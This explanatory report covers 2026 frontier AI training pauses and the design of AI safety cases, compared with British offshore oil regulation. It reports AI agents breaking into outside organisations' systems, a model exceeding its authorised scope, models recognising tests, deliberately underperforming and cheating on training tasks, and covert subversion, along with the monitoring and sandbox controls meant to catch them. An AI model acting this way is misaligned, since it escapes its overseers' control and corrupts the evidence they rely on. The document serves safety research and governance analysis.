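The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to evidence of restraint. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The reported failure concerned how the model tended to behave when given a limited job, rather than a capability threshold, which measures what a model *can* do. However, OpenAI's decision is known only through press reports, and the test results are not public.

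Anthropic's first stoppage was smaller. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, dated 31 August, explains that the company paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks and halted outside evaluations of its models' cyber abilities. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Anthropic, like Meta, had disclosed cases in which its models gained access to real organisations during evaluations. Those cases are the most likely reason for the stoppage.

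In the November delay, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, and it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. Amodei wrote that the company had recently decided to require better alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) and security before this training begins (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months, and that more than a hundred further transfers were under way. The company now has to train and run its most sensitive models on computing clusters with tightly restricted access.

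### The 14-day wait

Along with the delay, Anthropic announced an experiment in which it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. Amodei worries about full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement, each faster than the last. He does not think today's models can do this, but he thinks models may be able to soon. The wait gives human researchers time to study a new model before it helps build the next one.

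The wait slows research less than its length suggests, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would let them work 10% faster, then during a 14-day wait they do 14 days' work instead of 15.4, a loss of 1.4 days. If it would double their speed, they lose 14 days. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on all frontier developers, who would lose six to nine days if the new model offered a 10% speedup. The wait therefore slows research most when a new model would speed it up a great deal, which is also when the danger that worries Amodei would be greatest.

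The difficulty is enforcement. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as capabilities and which counts as safety. Many projects could count as either. For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better researcher. Business Standard adds that developers have no common method for deciding whether a model is safe to use in training its successor, so it is unclear what the staff would have to find during the two weeks for Anthropic to extend them.

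### Four explanations

OpenAI's pauses are best explained as responses to incidents. In both July and September, the company stopped the kinds of runs that had gone wrong, those in which models could use tools or reach outside networks, and resumed them after changing the controls. OpenAI described the summer pause as acting on a commitment to slow or stop development whenever continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk. The company decides what counts as unacceptable, so the commitment is little help in predicting when it would stop without an incident.

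A capability threshold can't have triggered the summer stoppage, because OpenAI shut down its training service 18 days before it concluded that Astra might be Critical. The threshold later added requirements for work on Astra and may have helped to keep the largest run on hold. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports Altman as saying that frameworks such as OpenAI's had dealt mainly with the release of finished models and that the industry now needed tools for safe development. OpenAI has since begun to write a safety case before RL runs that it expects to improve a model's abilities substantially.

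But earlier incidents had not stopped training. OpenAI had paused access to its long-running model earlier in the year, and it had seen other warning signs weeks before the break-in. In July the harm was more serious and the victim was another company, which had disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the response was due to the danger and how much to the publicity.

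Political pressure was rising by September, when lawmakers were urging AI companies to slow down. The pause became public hours after OpenAI's awkward disclosure about federal websites. If the pause began on about 20 September, the disclosure did not cause it, but the attention that followed may have broadened it. The White House was not threatening to impose a pause, and President Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

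Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain. Amodei presented it as voluntary and wrote that it was not prompted by a safety or security incident, or by any credible concern that one had occurred. In February, Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause, and its remaining promises to delay depend on what competitors do. If Amodei's account is accurate, a developer can postpone an expensive training run without a public emergency or a binding rule, and Anthropic was still willing to wait after dropping its pledge.

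The pledge could still have been useful, because under the old policy Anthropic might have had to stop earlier or for longer, and outsiders would have had a written standard for judging the decision. The delay is also weak evidence of what the company would do if waiting did it much more harm, for example if a rival were about to overtake it. Incidents may also have influenced the decision, even without a specific one to prompt it. By November, Anthropic had dealt with break-ins by its own models and had seen OpenAI stop training twice. Amodei had already argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that building AI too fast was "reckless" and that progress in capabilities had to slow so that safety work could keep up.

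Anthropic also had commercial reasons to delay. Amodei said one of the delay's two main purposes was to better protect the new model's weights. The weights are among the company's most valuable assets, and Anthropic itself would bear most of the loss if they were stolen, whereas a bioweapon attack would mostly harm others. A purely self-interested company might therefore also have paid for better security. The delay may also have helped Anthropic's reputation. The stock-market filing of 26 October listed it as a risk to investors, and Amodei presented it to the public as a safety measure on 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading.

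The Associated Press reports that the shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of his essay. Some funds had to buy because MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, so the delay does not explain the whole rise. Still, investors did not seem to regard the six-week delay as a serious loss.

### What rivals did, and what waiting cost

The pauses did not spread across the industry. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, while OpenAI still had some or all of its frontier training on hold because of its research model incident. Google went on releasing models through the autumn. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic, counts four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, ending with Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Google says Neon ranks first on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index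 of coding agents. Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". None of this shows that Google was careless, since a company can release models often and still test them well.

According to ETV Bharat, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested in mid-September that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and said that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns. His position leaves each company to decide when to wait. But Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing". The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had continued to release advanced models despite their public calls for a slowdown.

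Sceptics see this as evidence that the pauses were mostly for show. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares started trading, so the products that brought in money that quarter arrived on schedule. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. In that case, there could have been a six-week gap without Anthropic giving up any work. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, replies that moving large numbers of researchers to safety is itself a sacrifice. This is fair, since those researchers cannot spend the same hours improving capabilities, but Anthropic has not published figures for measuring the loss.

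Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, has a different suspicion, Freedom Bunker reports. He argues that Anthropic's proposed rules would let established companies with large legal teams shut out newcomers, and that Amodei does not consider how to keep in check the officials who could stop AI work. His argument bears more on the proposed law than on whether the delay was genuine, because a delay that supports a lobbying campaign can still reduce risk.

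Other critics think the companies are doing too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction. But he expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Lifland is right about the time needed, a delay of six weeks or 90 days would make little difference unless other countries slowed down too.

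The companies reply that waiting has set them back. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, which is much less than 20% of its total computing. Brockman said that the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. In their essay of 30 November, summarised in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), Altman and Brockman added that the September pause had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

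Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", given how close together the American companies are. There is some support for this from METR, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, six weeks of lost progress in late 2026 would equal about twelve weeks at the old rate. Twelve weeks is an upper limit, however, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the delay.

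A longer wait earlier in the year may have set Anthropic back more. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Even so, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) described the company in November as being at the forefront of AI development.

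## Safety cases for frontier AI: how the argument is built

In a safety case, a developer has to argue that a system is safe enough before anything goes wrong, and support each step with evidence. Most of the pauses of 2026, by contrast, came after something had gone wrong. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice of writing safety cases in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) lists car making, healthcare and high-rise buildings among the fields that have since adopted it. Researchers began to adapt it to frontier AI in 2024, and in the same year the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, made it a research programme. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

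### Who has to prove what

Under a capability threshold, a developer can proceed if its tests reveal nothing alarming, and anyone who still thinks the model is dangerous has to produce the evidence. A rule that requires a safety case instead makes the developer produce evidence that the model is safe. The difference matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was in Anthropic's assessments of biological risk. People can argue about such a result indefinitely under a threshold, but under a safety-case rule it means the developer has not made its case and cannot proceed.

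In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues propose that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. They use "development" to cover designing a system, training it and adding safeguards, and "deployment" to cover releasing it to certain users or applying it to certain real tasks. They count a system as safe enough if it poses no unacceptable risk, so a developer does not have to show that nothing could go wrong. They think safety cases can be useful both in companies' own decisions and in government regulation.

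*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies, quotes Anthropic's earlier promise to develop an "affirmative case" about models that pursue goals their developer did not intend. Anthropic would have had to identify the most immediate risks from such models and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. It has since rewritten the policy.

A safety case shifts the burden of proof to the developer only if somebody can reject it. If the people who want to train a model also approve its safety case, writing the case can become a formality. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", and the official review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft made the danger well known.

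### The parts of a case

A safety case begins with a top claim, such as "this model will not give anyone serious help with a cyberattack", and a description of the setting in which the claim should hold. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers describe the setting by drawing a boundary around the parts of the world that count as the system, usually the parts the designer controls, and then stating the conditions outside it. If the boundary is too small, nobody deals with some risks the designer is responsible for, and if it is too large, the designer has to answer for things it cannot influence. For a frontier model, the system might include the filters on users' requests and the staff who can reach the weights, while the conditions would cover who may use the model and with what software tools.

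According to Long, engineers' safety arguments usually address harm from intended use rather than deliberate harm. This approach does not suit frontier AI, because hostile users are among developers' main concerns.

The developer next divides the top claim into sub-claims that together imply it. Each sub-claim needs evidence and an argument for why that evidence supports it. Many engineers draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of symbols for claims, arguments and evidence. A *defeater* is a doubt that would undermine one of the steps, such as a reason to think that a sub-claim is false, or that the evidence would look the same whether the sub-claim was true or false. The developer has to answer each defeater or openly accept that some doubt remains.

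### Four ways to argue that an AI system is safe

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) focuses on catastrophes, defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and sorts the possible arguments into four categories.

| Argument | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe even if it, or its user, tried |
| Control | The system might be able to, but monitoring, restricted access and other measures would prevent it |
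| Trustworthiness | The system could cause a catastrophe but will reliably behave as its developer intends |
| Deference | AI advisers that have earned trust judge the system to be safe |

The table lists the arguments roughly in order of how capable the system is. Inability is the easiest claim to test, but developers can no longer make it once models become capable enough. OpenAI, for example, could not have claimed inability in cybersecurity for GPT-6 Astra, which it had classed as Critical in that field. Control depends on measures that people can inspect and attack. To argue trustworthiness, a developer must know how a model will behave in untested situations. Deference is for systems too advanced for humans to assess, but the developer must still show that the advisers are trustworthy, which is the hardest claim to establish.

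A developer can combine these arguments. It might use an inability argument for biological weapons and a control argument for cyberattacks, as long as the evidence for one does not depend on an assumption that the other contradicts.

### A small case, step by step

A hypothetical developer wants to sell a modest programming model. The top claim in its safety case is that the model cannot give serious help with a cyberattack. "Serious help" means that a person with ordinary programming skills could break into a well-defended company network with the model but not without it. The developer will sell access through its own online service for six months, and customers will not be able to download or retrain the model.

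| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer has listed every route by which the model could give serious help | Interviews with security experts; records of past attacks | There is a route that nobody thought of |
| 2. A model that could help by any of these routes would solve at least one of the developer's 40 test tasks | Experts' ratings of the tasks; results from stronger models known to be helpful to attackers | An attacker may need help with only one step, which the tasks leave out |
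| 3. This model solves none of the tasks, even when testers try to draw out its full ability | Test results with software tools, repeated attempts and extra training | The testers missed a better technique, or the model deliberately underperformed |
| 4. Customers will have only the model and tools that were tested, for the whole six months | A security review; limits on customers' access | Somebody steals the weights, or customers connect a powerful new tool |

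If all four sub-claims are true, the top claim follows. Serious help would have to come through one of the listed routes, and a model that could provide that help would have solved at least one task. This model solved none, and customers cannot get a stronger version than the one the developer tested.

The 40 test results support only the third sub-claim. Without the second sub-claim, the developer would know that the model failed some exercises but not whether those failures mean it is harmless. Feakins and colleagues find this gap in a published template for cyber inability cases, which puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument to connect the two.

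Suppose testers give the model a little extra training on security exercises and it then solves three of the 40 tasks. The third sub-claim is now false. The developer might reply that customers cannot retrain the model, but a thief could, so the case would then depend much more on the fourth sub-claim. The developer could instead stop claiming that the model is unable to help attackers and argue that it will refuse to, or decide not to sell the model. Because the argument is in writing, a reviewer can see exactly which part the developer has changed.

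### How small doubts add up

Suppose the developer is 95% confident in each sub-claim. If the four are independent, so that learning whether one is true gives no information about the others, the chance that they are all true is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

Even without assuming that the four sub-claims are independent, the developer can calculate a lower limit on the chance that all of them are true. Each has a 5% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most the sum, 20%, and the chance that all four are true is at least 80%. That chance is highest, at 95%, when all four would be false in the same circumstances.

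A shared weakness can raise the total because the calculation takes the four figures of 95% as given. In practice, the weakness may mean that all four are too high. If there is a 20% chance that the model hides its abilities, and hiding them would make a sub-claim false, then nobody should be more than 80% confident in that sub-claim.

These percentages measure confidence in the argument. The model may be harmless even if a sub-claim is false, for instance because the route the developer overlooked is too difficult for it. Still, an argument with nearly a one-in-five chance of containing a false step is a poor basis for accepting a risk of catastrophe. To guarantee 95% confidence overall, the developer would need 98.75% in each of four sub-claims, or 99.5% in each of ten, so adding sub-claims does not necessarily strengthen a case. The individual figures usually come from experts' judgement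 and can seem more precise than they are.

### What a clean run of tests can show

Suppose the developer gives up the claim of inability and trains the model to refuse requests for help with attacks. It now needs a new sub-claim, that the model gives serious help in response to fewer than 1 in 10,000 such requests. Let *p* be the chance of failure in a single test. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves reasonably open, set this chance equal to 5%:

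(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system passes 300 tests with no failures, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. This means that if the true rate were above that limit, 300 passes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence level takes about 30,000 tests with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure.

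Even at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a million such requests in a year would produce about 100 successes. The tests must also be independent, and 30,000 rewordings of the same request are not. Attackers are not a random sample of users either, because they search for wording that works, and once one of them finds it, others can copy it. The developer can reduce this problem by paying skilled people to attack the model, but this measures how hard a break-in is rather than how often one happens.

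The inference is weaker still if a model recognises tests, as Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often do. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of the tests and always refuses in those, whatever it would do for a real attacker. Only the remaining tests are informative, so the limit becomes

*p* ≈ 3/((1 − *r*) × *n*)

If the model recognises 90% of 30,000 tests, only 3,000 of them count, and the limit rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises all of them, a clean run gives no evidence about real use, and running more tests of the same kind would not help. The developer does not know *r* either. It can make tests look more like real work or study the model's written reasoning, but each method adds its own sub-claim, for example that the written reasoning would reveal that the model had recognised the test.

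A model may also undermine an inability case by deliberately doing badly when it recognises a test of its abilities. The third sub-claim in the invented case would then look true when it was false. This is one reason to give the model extra training on the tasks, which makes a hidden ability more likely to appear.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies safety cases to reinforcement learning. OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company called an "aspirational north star". It conceded that it would be hard to make a case for an AI model as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each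 level of capability.

The proposal covers an earlier decision than OpenAI's existing rules did. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) described a risk process for models the company had released and, in some cases, for models it used internally. By the autumn, after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, others also saw a need for earlier controls. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute warns that risks now emerge during development. The institute offers to help developers agree on good practice but does not seek to impose requirements.

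The fullest description of OpenAI's guidelines comes from 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The training team has to cover three subjects in its documentation:

- **Alignment.** Staff and automated tools review the training data and repair flawed tasks in which a model could earn a high score by cheating. The team also tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in response.
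- **Containment.** Several layers of security surround the isolated environment, or sandbox, in which the model works, and testers keep trying to break out of it. The company stores records of what its agents do in a form that nobody can alter later.
- **Monitoring.** Automated monitors must catch known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically.

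Once the team has written the safety case, another employee looks for weaknesses in the argument and sets them out in a dissent report, with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The company should also have a plan for pausing every affected run if a later discovery, such as a new security flaw, might invalidate the case.

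IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that the leaders responsible for a training run would answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. Staff should also be able to trace where the company has used a misaligned model's output, such as to generate training data or grade another model. Otherwise, a fault in one model could pass to its successors after the original run had stopped.

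The veto and the dissent report are the strongest parts of the design, because a training team cannot simply approve its own argument. But everyone who can veto a run works for the company, and the head of research may also be responsible for that run. Auditors and internal oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee would have enough access to check the argument, but 卜's account gives neither a veto.

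thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would ideally give vetoes to the board and to technical staff as well, so that the power does not sit at one level of management. He also wants OpenAI to treat a model's attempt to break the rules as an incident even when the safeguards stop it. Another of his objections concerns the reliance on lists of risks, which is the weakness of the first sub-claim in the invented case, since a list cannot include a danger that nobody has imagined. He supports the guidelines but does not think that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

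In September much of this was still a proposal. OpenAI was putting the recommendations into practice, expected to revise them over the following weeks, and was still writing the framework that would turn them into rules. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal deployment, and again before it went to outside users. Internal safety advisers "may" review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The word "may" leaves it unclear which decisions must go to the advisers.

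OpenAI also now trains its frontier models without live internet access and continues to run escape tests like those from its September pause. This is useful evidence for the containment part of a safety case, but it quickly goes out of date, because a model that improves during training may become better at escaping than the models that tested its sandbox.

### Cases that outsiders can read

Published work on AI safety cases consists largely of plans for them. Feakins and colleagues give an illustrative list of 13 documents from researchers and companies, made up of proposals, templates, examples, sketches and two companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic's entries are its framework and *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*. The list includes no finished safety case for a named model that a company was about to sell, and none of the research in it had been formally peer reviewed.

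Anthropic's Risk Reports come closer to being safety cases, and METR's partial disagreement with one of them is an example of what an outsider can add. However, a Risk Report has to assess a danger, whereas a safety case argues for a conclusion chosen in advance.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research prefers risk reports to safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people's judgement worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone whose job is to show that a model is safe may stop looking for problems once the argument seems complete. OpenAI's dissent report is a partial remedy, as long as the person who writes it does not suffer for delaying a colleague's training run.

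OpenAI has also arranged some outside scrutiny. On 16 November it signed agreements with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI describes their first assessments as "complementing our safety cases", as quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will have six people inside the company for four months. They will examine four claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert attempts to work against its developer:

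1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These could serve as the sub-claims of a safety case, and they depend on one another. If the fourth is false, the third becomes much harder to support, because having no recorded attempts is weak evidence if nobody would have noticed one.

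Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The reports cannot use what employees tell Apollo unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Readers may therefore learn Apollo's verdict on a claim without seeing all the evidence for it. In thezvi's view, the arrangement also gives Apollo less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

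### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins and Habli are safety researchers at the University of York, and Morgan teaches at its law school. They want AI developers to use safety cases but think that most work so far has adopted the term without using enough of the method. Advocates for AI safety cases cite their record in dangerous industries, but Feakins and colleagues argue that this record is no reason to expect safety cases to work for AI if the techniques that produced it do not carry over.

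Their main complaint is that work on AI safety cases covers too little of a system's life. Clymer and colleagues focus on whether a developer should deploy a system during a particular period, and much of the later work also starts from a finished model. The developer tests the model, finds nothing seriously wrong and argues from that result that it is safe. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because its makers reduced particular dangers at each stage of design, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. A safety case should therefore begin before development and continue until the system goes out of use.

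Feakins and colleagues also object to two specific proposals from Clymer and colleagues. The first is to turn some arguments into fixed standards, whereas the British tradition sets goals and lets each developer argue for its own way of meeting them. The second is that a reviewer could read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. This is weak evidence against OpenAI's dissent report, which has a similar purpose, because a method rejected as a replacement for safety cases might still improve them.

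*Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety*, a 2025 paper from AISI, implies that arguments about a company's culture and training matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think the opposite is more likely, because people understand advanced systems less well and so depend more on the organisation that runs them. They also object to the paper's idea of a separate safety case for pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next. OpenAI's plan to write cases for individual training runs could have the same fault unless the company connects the cases.

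### What the engineers would change

Feakins and colleagues would start by identifying hazards, the possible sources of harm, and keeping a running *hazard log* that records each one and who is dealing with it. The developer would remove a hazard where it could. Otherwise it would make the harm less likely or less severe, and a named person would decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

To address the risk of biological weapons, a developer might begin with the training data, but it cannot remove all dangerous knowledge from them. It could then train the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, and add further safeguards because this training is imperfect. It would also have to record any side effects of the training, such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

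Under a rule from British safety law, a developer must reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Feakins and colleagues suggest that this helps with existential risks, where the harm is so great that even a tiny probability seems unacceptable. The help is limited, though, because almost no cost is disproportionate to reducing a practically unlimited harm, so a developer cannot use the rule to decide when the model is safe enough.

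They also sketch a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Its two example hazards are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's goals while pursuing different ones. For each hazard, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The sketch shows where evidence would go, but it does not settle whether anyone could find good enough evidence about deceptive alignment.

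### What can be said in reply

The criticized researchers had anticipated some of these objections. Buhl and colleagues include development in their proposal and briefly discuss the later stages of a system's life. Clymer and colleagues write that their framework "could also be adapted to decisions about whether to continue AI training". Feakins and colleagues acknowledge both points but want much more detail. OpenAI's proposal, made months after their paper, partly addresses the complaint about timing, but a case that starts at reinforcement learning still comes after pretraining.

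A more serious reply is that older methods may not work on advanced AI, even if developers follow them faithfully. Long, a doctoral student also at York, argues that applying them soon raises unsolved scientific problems about how intelligent agents work. The system boundary is one place where the older methods could fail. A boundary around OpenAI's own machines would have left out part of the danger from the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they reached another company's computers. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods to work poorly on systems this uncertain, but they think enough of the other methods will carry over to be useful.

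Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that even a strict version would be enough. In the scheme he criticises, a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy. If they are unconvinced, it must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Even if the company never deployed a dangerous model, thieves could steal its research discoveries and misuse them. Requiring a safety case before each training run would make any halt come earlier, but it would not protect the discoveries unless the case also covered security.

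Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Strict auditors would therefore reject every such case, and the most advanced work would stop. He expects auditors to give in to pressure to let the work continue, so companies would go on as before, but with official approval.

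## Offshore oil and the Nimrod aircraft: safety cases in older industries

Britain's offshore oil industry can help test Westover's fear that people who review safety cases will give in to pressure. Since 30 November 1995 it has been illegal to run an oil or gas installation in British waters unless the regulator has accepted its safety case. The Ministry of Defence also used safety cases for its aircraft, but no outside regulator could refuse them. In 2006 the Ministry lost a Nimrod whose safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

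### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

Piper Alpha was a large production platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, workers restarted a pump after maintenance, and flammable condensate leaked from a faulty flange. The explosions and fire killed 167 of the 229 people on board.

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the platform's managers had taken a "dangerously superficial approach" to safety. The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned* reports a 2018 speech in which he said the managers had no doubt about what an explosion would do. Earlier reports had told them that the resulting fire would be almost impossible to fight, but they rejected underwater isolation valves and fireproofing as impractical. This comes close to recklessness, because they knew how severe the danger was and carried on without reducing it.

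Cullen also criticised the Department of Energy, which inspected the platforms. *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, by Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, describes the old rules as detailed prescriptions that encouraged a "compliance mentality". A company that followed them had little reason to study the particular dangers of its platform.

Cullen's 1990 report made 106 recommendations. One was that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated large industrial plants on land, should take over from the Department of Energy. Another was that each operator should have to demonstrate safety to the HSE in a safety case. According to the minister's statement in Hansard (1990), no new installation should start work until the regulator had accepted its case.

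### What operators had to show, and what HSE could refuse

The regulations came into force on 31 May 1993. A safety case had to show that the company had an adequate system for managing safety, had identified the hazards that could cause a major accident, and had reduced the risks to workers as far as reasonably practicable. Cullen had also wanted each case to cover a temporary refuge from fire and smoke, and the means of escape and rescue. Most operators supported their arguments with quantitative risk assessment, which estimates how often each kind of accident will happen and how many people it will kill.

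HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes the first two years. Companies submitted 216 cases for existing installations, all by the November 1993 deadline, and could keep operating for another two years while HSE assessed the cases. If assessors had a concern, they sent the company an Issue Note. A Level 1 note meant HSE would not accept the case until the company resolved the problem, and a Level 2 note meant the problem might prevent acceptance. By March 1995 HSE had issued 13 Level 1 notes and 575 Level 2 notes. A company could ask HSE's governing members to review a refusal, but no dispute had reached that stage.

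Some companies made expensive changes in response, at costs of up to about £8 million.

| Installation | HSE's concern | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling rig | The owner had not shown that the risks to workers were tolerable, and had not committed itself to upgrades | Withdrew the safety case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain |
| Drilling rig | The risk calculations had fundamental flaws | Redid much of the analysis and resubmitted parts of the case |
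| Floating production platform | The mooring system could fail catastrophically | Replaced six mooring lines |
| Fixed platform | The company had not justified its level of risk | Brought safety upgrades forward by up to a year |

The withdrawn rig is the best evidence that the power to refuse changed a company's conduct. Its owner gave up the British market after a recorded objection from a regulator that could have made the rig illegal to operate. Most objections achieved less. In a sample HSE analysed, about 10% of Issue Notes led to tangible safety improvements, and the rest produced clearer arguments or extra information. HSE thought its indirect effect might have been at least as large, because companies that expected a thorough review had a reason to find and repair faults first. It could not measure this effect.

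HSE had less influence over new designs. Companies also had to submit a safety case at the design stage, and some of the first 13 arrived too late for HSE's comments to make much difference. A detailed case will almost inevitably be late, because the details emerge as the project develops. An AI developer writing a safety case before a training run would face the same difficulty. Mondaq's *New safety case regulations for the offshore oil and gas industry* explains that under the 2005 regulations, a company had to notify HSE of a design and take proper account of HSE's comments, but did not need HSE to accept the notification.

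### Whether the platforms became safer

HSE compared the companies' estimates of risk before and after their planned repairs on 13 installations. Expected deaths across all 13 fell from 4 a year to 1.19, or by about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for most of the reduction. On one of them, built in the 1970s, the operator put a worker's annual risk of death at 3.9 in 1,000 before the repairs and 0.83 in 1,000 after. For the roughly 310 people who worked there in rotation, expected deaths fell from about 1.2 a year to 0.26. However, these were the companies' own estimates, and they assumed repairs that were not yet complete.

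The best record of outcomes is HSE's count of hydrocarbon releases, which are escapes of oil or gas that could start a fire like the one on Piper Alpha. It cannot show what happened before the reforms, because the database was itself one of Cullen's recommendations. WiredGov's *Offshore Hydrocarbon Releases Down in 2001/2* (2003) dates its start to October 1992, eight months before the safety-case regulations came into force.

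HSE classes releases as minor, significant or major. The figures below combine significant and major releases. They come from FABIG's *HSE RR672* for 2001/02, Liability Risk and Insurance's *HSE figures on offshore oil and gas leaks* for the next three periods, and OEUK's *Hydrocarbon Releases* (2020) for 2019.

| Period | Major or significant releases |
|---|---|
| 2001/02 | 113 |
| 2008/09 | 61 |
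| 2009/10 | 85 |
| 2010/11 | 73 |
| 2019 | 51 |

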